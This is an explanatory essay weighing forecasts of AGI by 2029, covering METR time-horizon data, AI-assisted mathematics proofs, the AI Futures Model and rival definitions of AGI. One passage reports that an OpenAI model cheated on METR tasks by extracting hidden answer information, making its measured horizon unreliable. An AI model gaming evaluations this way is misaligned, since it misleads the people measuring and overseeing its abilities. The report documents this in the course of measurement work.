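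The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research. About a fifth were students. The 76% figure may be based on answers from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning, and 31% those on AI with physical bodies. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the figure is based on roughly 150 to 260 people who cared enough about the subject to choose it.

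Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 62% thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning programs that follow explicit rules of logic. Marcus has long argued for combining such programs with neural networks. The Riemann proof gives this view some support, because Lean, a symbolic program, confirmed that the steps were valid. But Lean only checked the argument, and a language model did much of the work of finding it.

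The society collected these opinions before GPT-5 and Astra. It returned to AGI in December 2025 with a filmed discussion among experts, which AIhub published as *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025). The survey is good evidence that doubt about scaling was respectable and common in early 2025, but not of what the same researchers would answer now.

### New ideas in mathematics

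Events in 2026 refuted the old objection that a system trained on human writing could only rearrange what people already knew. As late as March, Dupoux and his co-authors listed the concern that language models can't learn anything beyond current human knowledge because they don't interact with an environment.

Mathematics is a good place to test this, because an unsolved problem has no existing proof to copy. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Marcus (2026) called the result "clearly impressive" in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, but told readers to check the fine print. Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid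 flow, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

In the summer, sceptics could still argue that the largest problems needed something more. Schneier (2026) wrote in August, in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math*, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics". The Riemann hypothesis was a natural test of these doubts. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had explained in March that people prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

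Alpöge's account of the proof fits the second description. Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a different number system. One argument for that version depends on multiplicity, the number of times a function reaches zero at the same point, and nobody knew what could play that role for the whole numbers. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem* (2026) quotes his explanation that he steered the work toward the right setting and that Claude then found the substitute. It was a long chain of "theta lifts", which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge expected this step to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", and IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some of Claude's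 advances went beyond his command of the mathematics.

Claude combined theta lifts, which already existed, with an old strategy. A critic could say this was not a new idea, but by that standard most human mathematicians have never had one either. Brown's remark is more convincing. James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, so it is too early to know whether it will open a new field. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which should make it easier to study. Alpöge, who had been planning for this problem since his student days, set the direction rather than asking Claude what was worth proving.

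Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming, and that the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. This contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence develops in a fixed order. *Continual Learning Exam* ranks learning abilities in five tiers and assumes that each requires all the ones below it. It places current agents in the first tier, where fixed rules decide what the agent learns from, with early signs of the second. The fourth tier is original research on a problem that someone else has chosen. Claude did much of what that tier describes without having mastered the second. Critics were wrong to infer from weak everyday learning that original research must be far away, and optimists could be making a similar mistake if they infer from the research that everyday learning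 must be close.

### Why Hassabis names the same gaps

Hassabis agrees with much of the critics' list. In the April interview he called continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory "still unsolved" and said that AGI would probably require all of them, according to Glasp's *How to Achieve Artificial General Intelligence* (2026). He also said that the systems needed to be more consistent. At the time he expected AGI in about 2030, and he has since moved that date earlier.

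A forecaster can take the gaps in current methods seriously, think a breakthrough by 2029 unlikely, and still consistently give AGI an even chance by then. Hassabis thinks current methods will be part of the final design, and The AI Corner quotes him saying that he can't imagine them turning out to be "a dead end". He gave roughly even odds that one or two big new ideas would also be needed. Suppose there is an 80% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 if improving existing methods is enough. With even odds that it is enough, the overall chance reaches 50% as long as there is at least a 20% chance of finding and applying the missing ideas in time. LeCun would reject the even odds, because he puts the chance that existing methods are enough close to zero.

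For a quarter of a century, Marcus says, people in the field have told him "we're working on it" about these gaps and predicted a solution the next year with a little more data. Hassabis's own lists lend him some support. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, Hassabis said models lacked reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory, and complained that they were inconsistent. Memory and consistency were still on his list in April 2026, but "reasoning" had become "long-term reasoning", which fairly reflects what had improved. The remaining objections are good reasons to doubt anyone who is certain of 2029, but weaker reasons to call the date implausible, since nobody has shown that any of these gaps will take more than three years to close.

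### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, compare AI with electricity and the internet in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that a new ability has little effect until it has become a useful product and people and organisations have changed how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They have also argued that AGI is not a useful milestone, because no particular level of ability would set off sudden economic change.

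The proofs of 2026 are only weak evidence against this view, because a model's ability to solve a problem about prime numbers doesn't by itself change how hospitals work. But the view is compatible with Legg's forecast, since minimal AGI could arrive by 2028 and still take twenty years to transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor mainly disagree with people who expect a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" to change the world within a few years of its arrival.

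## The case that AGI by 2029 is credible

A forecaster needs a reason to expect AGI by 2029 beyond the fact that nobody can rule it out. The usual method is to take something that has grown steadily, such as computing power or the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete, and work out when it will reach a level that matters. These forecasts are easier to check than an executive's hunch, because anyone can change an assumption and see how far the date moves.

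### Todd's four drivers

In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who founded the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, argued that four things were improving AI and could all continue until at least 2028. One was pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each year, companies were using about four times as much computing power, and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient. Together these increased what forecasters call effective compute twelvefold a year. Todd estimated that it had grown about 300,000-fold between GPT-2, which could just about stay on topic for a couple of paragraphs, and GPT-4, which beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. On the same trend, it would grow another 300,000-fold by about 2028.

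Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers began to work well in 2024. The model writes out its reasoning, a program checks the answer, and training makes reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. GPT-4 had barely beaten guesswork on science questions aimed at people with doctorates. OpenAI's o1, which had this extra training, got 70% right, about as many as the doctorate holders. Todd thought this training had cost the Chinese company DeepSeek only about $1 million for its R1 model, so the largest companies could afford to spend a thousand times more.

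Companies could also get better answers from a finished model by giving it more computing power when it answers. Todd estimated that o1 could reason usefully for the equivalent of an hour, compared with a minute for its predecessor. His last driver was better software for agents, which lets a model repeatedly plan, act and check the result. With a simple version of such software, GPT-4 solved about 20% of a set of real programming problems that typically take a person an hour, and o3, a later OpenAI model, reportedly solved over 70%.

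Todd expected this growth to slow between 2028 and 2032. The largest training runs would cost about $10 billion by 2028, the next tenfold increase would require hundreds of billions in investment, and the one after that trillions. AI chips would use about 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would take 40%. The number of researchers couldn't keep multiplying either. On his argument, the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is therefore highest in the next few years, while computing power and the workforce are growing fastest, and falls once they slow.

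He put the odds of AI with transformative effects by around 2030 at roughly even, though he said his estimate could range from 30% to 80% depending on the day. More data on computing power would not narrow that range much, because effective compute measures what goes into a model, and nobody knows how much of it AGI needs. To predict a date, forecasters also need to measure what models can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

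The measure they use most is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced it as the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. The time horizon therefore describes how hard a task is rather than how long the model works, since agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

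METR starts with a collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result. METR (2026) enlarged the collection in January from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

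The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated. From the results METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a person would need, as it explains in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. One can write the curve as

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where t is the person's time, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, h is about 17.4 hours. The same curve crosses 80% at about 3.1 hours, which makes b about 0.8. It gives the model a 91% chance on a task that would take a person one hour and a 34% chance on one that would take a 40-hour week.

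Those percentages are averages over tasks that vary a lot. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always completed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The latest horizons

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from the data file that METR was publishing in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

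| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
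| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

Todd had extrapolated that models would reach a horizon of about six hours by the end of 2026, and GPT-5.2 got there a year early because progress had sped up. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but METR's latest fit for models since 2023 gives a doubling time of 129 days, or just over four months, with an interval of 104 to 158 days. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher writes that forecasts made a month earlier, at the start of 2026, already felt much too conservative. At the seven-month pace, the best model would have reached just under 20 hours by the end of the year, and Mythos Preview came close to that in April.

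The faster pace may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January figures, attributes it to companies rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning. This was easy while such training was a small part of their computing budgets, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budgets do. The essay therefore predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027.

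The growth rate of time horizons has also become harder to measure, because the best models can now do most of METR's tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) pointed to the huge uncertainty interval for Opus 4.6 and argued that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact. METR's David Rein had given a similar warning: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR considers time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

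Cheating makes time horizons even harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answer instead of doing the task. Its 50% time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those runs, and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

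In November METR responded with longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that progress is fast and increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America (2026) reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* that some abilities were still growing exponentially.

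### From three hours to a work-year

Suppose that AI could take over all of a company's programming once it had an 80% horizon of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours. Mythos Preview had a horizon of about three hours in April 2026, so reaching 2,000 would take about 9.4 doublings. AI would get there in mid-2029 if the horizon doubled every four months, or in mid-2030 if it doubled every 5.5 months.

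Nobody knows that a work-year is the right requirement, so it helps to try others:

| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 3 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 5.5 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month (167 hours) | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Late 2028 |
| 1 work-year (2,000 hours) | 9.4 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2030 |
| 3 work-years (6,000 hours) | 11.0 | Late 2029 | Spring 2031 |
| 10 work-years (20,000 hours) | 12.7 | Mid-2030 | Early 2032 |
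| 100 work-years (200,000 hours) | 16.0 | Summer 2031 | Summer 2033 |

Making the requirement ten times harder delays the date by only 13 to 18 months. The argument's best feature is that a forecaster can be badly wrong about the requirement and still be roughly right about the date. Errors in the doubling time shift the date more. METR's interval of 104 to 158 days is enough to move the date in the one-year row from December 2028 to April 2030, and a return to the old seven-month pace would move it to the autumn of 2031.

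The dates in the table also depend on every doubling taking equally long. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the work-year arrives in about May 2028, or in early 2031 if each takes 10% longer. AI that helps with AI research could speed the trend up, while the limits on money, power and chips that Todd described could slow it down. Mid-2029 is a reasonable central estimate for someone who expects the recent pace to hold, with a year or two of uncertainty on either side even if the method is sound.

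### The AI Futures Model

Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have turned this kind of arithmetic into a simulation. Their December 2025 AI Futures Model forecasts when companies will build an Automated Coder, which they define as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to code. At first, they used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute such a system would need. The model simulates how quickly companies will get there, given their computing power, their researchers and the help that AI itself gives them. Because that help grows, progress can be faster than in a straight extrapolation.

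| Forecaster | Median in December 2025 | Median in early 2026 | Median in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 |
| Eli Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | – | – | January 2029 |

The group has revised its dates in both directions. In 2025, when it published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, Lifland's median for a similar but slightly harder milestone was 2030. The December model moved his median about two years later, and the next update moved it most of the way back. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that METR's new data and newly tested models led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, based on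 his own favorable impression of a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. At his new doubling time, that change alone makes his forecast about six months earlier.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two methods that don't depend on METR's tasks. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, meaning how many times faster engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the Automated Coder in May 2028.

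The present uplift is hard to measure. Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4 in an April survey, while a METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives the autumn of 2027 with an uplift of 4 and the spring of 2029 with 1.2. The other new method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue to a level that the forecasters guess would correspond to an Automated Coder.

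All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had produced the estimates, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards what they already believed. Kokotajlo also took into account the group's finding that events had moved at about 70–90% of the speed of *AI 2027*.

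The full forecasts are much wider than the medians suggest. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 (10th percentile) to April 2030 (90th percentile), Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. They put the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2029 at a little under 90%, about 60% and about 50%, respectively. Halstead lowered his estimate from the 70% given by his version of the model because a model can't include obstacles that nobody has thought of.

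All of these figures assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically possible. The dates would be later if governments or the companies slowed it down. In October 2026, some press reports presented the group's later forecasts from the start of the year as new, although the group had already replaced them. Kokotajlo revised his outlook again in November.

### Work that a program cannot score

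Critics doubt that METR's tasks are a good guide to real work. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin cites differences that METR itself lists: a program scores every task, no task involves dealing with other agents, and few require the model to conserve a scarce resource or penalise it for a mistake. Witkin also objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people.

Errors in the human task times have turned out to matter little for the forecast date. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis without treating those times as exact. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 2.3-fold error is 1.2 doublings, which shifts the date by about five months in the worked example. An untested possibility is that METR's more skilled professionals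 did the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

Gary Marcus objected in May that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the graph covers only software. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he asked what the graph would look like at 95% or 99%. METR doesn't publish those figures because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them accurately, but the curve fitted to Mythos Preview implies a 95% horizon of about 27 minutes and a 99% horizon of under four minutes. If the 99% horizon grows as fast as the others, as METR expects, then at four months per doubling it would reach a work-year of programming around the spring of 2031, almost two years after the 80% horizon.

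OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. Roughly fitting a curve like METR's to those figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This horizon is far shorter than METR's, but it doubled in about five months, nearly as fast as METR's did.

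Results at 80% reliability are less encouraging. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Extrapolations of METR's trend give figures 33 and 41 times as long. If agents' performance on real work were improving at METR's pace, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October. The two findings are compatible if agents are learning to do harder tasks but still fail nearly as many easy ones as before. That would weaken the forecast, since a company can't dismiss its engineers if it has to check everything the agents do. Four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend, but if the slow growth continues for another year, the dates in the one-year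 row will look much too early.

Models are weaker still where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Earlier in the year, METR tried another measure, the budget below which an AI agent gets more improvement for the money than a person does. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test of this measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. With up to $10,000 per run, GPT-5.5 managed a gain of about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. These gains are small, but GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no real progress.

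In 2025, Todd called this problem the strongest case against his own argument, because reinforcement learning gets little training signal when nobody can check the answer quickly. He replied that reasoning skills learned on checkable problems would carry over at least partly to other work, and that an agent can break a long, vague project into shorter, clearer pieces. The 2026 results suggest that some of the skill does carry over, but more slowly than the METR graph alone would imply.

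### When no horizon is long enough

The worked example assumes that full automation corresponds to some finite horizon. Lifland and his co-authors say it is unclear whether any does. A good engineer can keep a project going for decades, learning along the way, so an AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. On that view, steady doubling would never reach full automation, however many rows were added to the table above.

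A trend that speeds up can reach an infinite horizon. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, starting from four months, then infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total (4 ÷ 0.1) and end in August 2029. No real system would follow that formula to the end, but it shows why forecasters with the same data can disagree so much, because a slightly shrinking doubling time changes the forecast from never to within four years. Forecasters can't yet tell from the evidence whether the doubling time is steady or shrinking. That uncertainty was one of the group's main reasons for preferring coding uplift, where the level that corresponds to an Automated Coder is easier to estimate. An Automated Coder also needs less than an infinite horizon if companies can split their programming into finite jobs, as they already do with human staff.

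### From automated coding to AGI

An Automated Coder could write all of a company's software and still be unable to run a school or negotiate a contract. The AI Futures Project argues that it would lead to AGI by speeding up AI research. Researchers could build and test ideas faster, and the resulting models would take over more of the research, until eventually they were at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and its members use "AGI" in this sense when they forecast a date.

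That last step could be quick or slow. Deciding which experiments to run is a different skill from coding, and experiments need computing power and time however quickly AI writes the code. To allow for delays that the model leaves out, Halstead makes the step from Automated Coder to top-expert AI take at least six months in a quarter of his simulations. If he is right that there is a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, and if top-expert AI had, say, an even chance of following in time, the chance of AGI as the group defines it by the end of 2029 would be about 30%.

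Shane Legg's minimal AGI is a much lower bar. Most people can't program at all, so a system could meet it without first replacing OpenAI's engineers. But the system would have to do things that most people do without thinking, such as learning a new job over several months. METR's tasks are self-contained and don't test that, so a longer time horizon is only indirect evidence that minimal AGI is close.

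## What would count as AGI

Two people who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they define it differently. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI reaches human level at ten kinds of intellectual work in 2023, 2024, 2025, 2026, 2026, 2027, 2028, 2029, 2032 and 2040. If AGI means human-level performance at most of the ten, it arrives in 2027, when AI reaches human level at the sixth. If it means all ten, it arrives thirteen years later, in 2040. Some of the definitions in use have the word "most", and others have "all" or "every".

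### Six definitions and their tests

Three of the best-known definitions of AGI come from OpenAI's charter, Legg and Hassabis. Critics and forecasters have written more detailed ones. Marcus and Brundage's *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (December 2024) lists the ten tasks of their bet. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score from 0 to 100%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the wording the institute put to a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments).

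| Definition | What the AI has to do | How anyone would know |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Be "highly autonomous" and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | The charter names no test |
| Legg's minimal AGI | Do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | It passes a set of such tasks, and people then search for months without finding one it fails |
| Hassabis's AGI | Show every cognitive ability humans have, including the highest creativity, and physical skill too | The Einstein Test covers part of it |
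| Marcus and Brundage | Do 8 of 10 listed tasks by the end of 2027 | Judges whom both men accept decide |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition | It scores 100% on tests adapted from those that psychologists give people |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks | More than half of the panel agrees that it exists |

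OpenAI's charter doesn't specify which humans a system has to outperform, whether physical work counts, or whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", a definition that doesn't mention work.

Legg described his two-stage test in the December 2025 interview that The Decoder reported. A company can publish only the benchmarks its model does well on, so in the second stage people would look for failures outside those benchmarks.

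Hassabis gave his fullest definition of AGI at Davos in January 2026, and Marcus (2026) transcribed it in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*. The system would have to not only solve a famous conjecture but also come up with a breakthrough conjecture itself. It would have to create a new genre of art, as Picasso did, and control a body as well as elite athletes do. According to CNA, Google DeepMind's own definition mentions only the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. If Hassabis still includes physical skill, his October forecast of two to three years also requires very fast progress in robotics. Marcus endorses the Davos definition and says that AGI won't arrive this decade, so he and Hassabis disagree about AI itself, and agreeing on terms would not settle their dispute.

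The tasks in the bet between Marcus and Brundage vary widely in difficulty. An ordinary adult might manage four of them: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, explaining a new novel, writing an accurate obituary of *New York Times* quality, and mastering a new video game within hours. Two need a professional's skill: writing persuasive legal briefs with no invented cases, and producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Three call for Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human involvement. The last is translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. The judges can allow roughly $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort for each task.

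A system must pass eight of those ten tasks, so it must do at least one of the three that require prize-winning work. An AI that could do everything a competent adult and a good lawyer can do, and also translate proofs, would still fail. So Forrester had a point about moved goalposts. Marcus also co-wrote Hendrycks's definition, which requires only the abilities of a well-educated adult, so he has endorsed two very different thresholds.

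Hendrycks and his colleagues took their ten areas from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from over a century of data on how people's scores on different mental tests vary together. Each area is worth 10 points out of 100. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Neither got any points for long-term memory storage, which includes remembering a story or a user's correction after a delay. GPT-5 missed 10 of its 43 points there and the other 33 across seven more areas, including speed and visual processing.

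*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which grades definitions on how well they could settle a claim about AGI, rates this one highly for breadth, because a company can't pass by picking the areas that suit its model. It gives the definition a lower rating for autonomy, because the definition doesn't say whether a system may depend on people to prompt it. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights, under which a system that scores 90% on processing speed earns nine points towards AGI even if it can't retain anything new. The objection is a good reason not to read 57% as "57% of the way there", but it doesn't affect the threshold, because a system needs all 100 points and could score at most 90 without memory.

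The Forecasting Research Institute's definition also requires that the AI be on sale and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. If a professional costs $60 an hour, an AI that did the same hour's work for $300 would still qualify. The definition compares the AI with how professionals performed in 2025, so people who improve by using AI don't raise the threshold. A footnote to the same article describes the threshold as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. That is considerably harder than beating the 90th percentile, so a panelist who relied on the footnote would presumably have given a later date.

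### Where the best public models stand

The strongest public models in early December 2026 are OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4. Much of the detailed evidence is about the original GPT-6 Astra from September, so it may understate what the newest models can do.

The models fail the two definitions that require "every" occupation or "all" abilities, because one counterexample is enough, and their writing is one. Zvi Mowshowitz was still complaining in late November that they write poorly, so they don't outperform the 90th-percentile novelist or speechwriter. They also lack the physical skill that Hassabis's Davos definition requires.

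Nobody can give these models the Einstein Test, because their training data includes general relativity. The nearest evidence comes from physicists who have worked with Astra. Inc. Russia reports that Venkatesa Chandrasekaran used it to develop a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity, and that Nathaniel Craig used it to propose a way of describing the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid of points, which physicists had been attempting for more than 50 years. Physicists are still debating the first proposal, and the second needs more research before anyone can use it. Even if both succeed, they would not meet Hassabis's test, which requires the machine to work out the theory independently.

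There is a strong case that the models can do two of the tasks on the Marcus–Brundage list, learning new video games and translating proofs into a form a computer can check. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games with no instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model invented a compact algebraic notation to keep track of objects, rules and unfinished plans. Claude translated proofs on a very large scale for the Riemann hypothesis, and Astra did so for the Navier–Stokes problem, but the bet is stricter, requiring success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics.

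Models that write badly look unlikely to produce prize-winning books or screenplays. If they fail at both, they must complete all eight of Marcus's other tasks to reach the required eight out of ten, including a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human involvement. The Riemann proof may be important enough to count as that discovery, but Levent Alpöge steered the work. OpenAI credits its Navier–Stokes proof to an unreleased model, and the AGI Society warns against crediting one system with the combined achievements of several. In September, Marcus gave Astra one or two points out of ten, according to Business Today. A score of two is now a safe minimum, but eight is a long way off unless the judges are generous.

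Hendrycks and his colleagues published scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5, both much older than these models, which would surely score higher on reasoning. Memory is harder to judge, because an agent that keeps notes might pass some of the storage tests even though its weights never change. Reynolds regards such methods as a way to "fake persistence", and if he is right, no current model can score above 90%. Even if notes count, a model would still need full marks on everything else.

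OpenAI's charter definition is harder to apply. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) reports that Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office processes, and 59.3% on the professional tasks of Agents' Last Exam. Astra did best where the rules were clear and a program could check the answer. These scores suggest that it can't yet do most office work unsupervised. They don't show whether it outperforms people, because a person might also fail many of these tasks. Glenn Lockwood quotes an August interview with *TIME* in which Altman said OpenAI was "not quite yet" at AGI.

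Minimal AGI is the definition that current models come closest to meeting. They easily beat most people at mathematics and programming, but Legg's test depends on what they do worst. Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. In the second stage of Legg's test, a team would spend months looking for such things, and finding one might be enough to fail the model. Legg evidently thinks the models fall short, since in late November he was still giving odds on minimal AGI arriving in the future.

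### The argument that AGI already exists

Four academics at the University of California San Diego think all these bars are too high. In a comment in *Nature* in early 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen and the data scientist and philosopher David Danks argued that large language models already have general intelligence. They reason that people have general intelligence even though no person knows everything, masters every field or avoids false memories, so machines shouldn't have to either. They don't require a body, and they point to Stephen Hawking, who worked almost entirely through text and synthesised speech.

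According to Erika Johnson, writing for the university, the four looked at increasingly demanding kinds of evidence instead of a single test. The first tier is ordinary conversation, and in a 2025 study judges in a Turing test took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second tier includes gold medals at academic olympiads, doctorate-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The four thought the best models had passed both tiers. They put revolutionary scientific discoveries in a third, superhuman tier and did not require them for AGI, since few people make any. Mathematical results from the following autumn have made that third tier look much less remote.

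In a reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi and colleagues objected to equating AGI with benchmark scores, which companies can often game. *Turing cycles* (2026) rejects the question. It argues that human-level intelligence consists of many related abilities, and that the history of intelligence testing shows how tempting it is to treat them as one thing. On this view, AI can have human-level intelligence in one sense and lack it in another.

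The comparison with individual people is harder to answer than these replies suggest. Henry Molaison could form almost no new long-term memories after brain surgery in 1953, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests, and nobody would say the surgery had removed his general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a model that retains nothing between conversations could still be intelligent. But Molaison couldn't have learned a new profession, and most predictions attached to AGI concern jobs and research. The four academics may be right about the word "intelligence". If so, the forecast of AGI by 2029 came true several years early, and an employer or a government can learn very little from it about what AI will be able to do by then.

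### When money depends on the definition

For several years, the definition of AGI determined what Microsoft would get from its investment in OpenAI. Microsoft's original licence covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to object. The two companies later agreed on a financial test, reportedly defining AGI as a system capable of generating $100 billion in profits (*Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says we’ve achieved AGI*).

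Profit is measurable but a poor guide to intelligence. Apple has earned about $100 billion in a single year, largely by selling phones. A true AGI might earn far less if several companies built one at the same time and competed on price.

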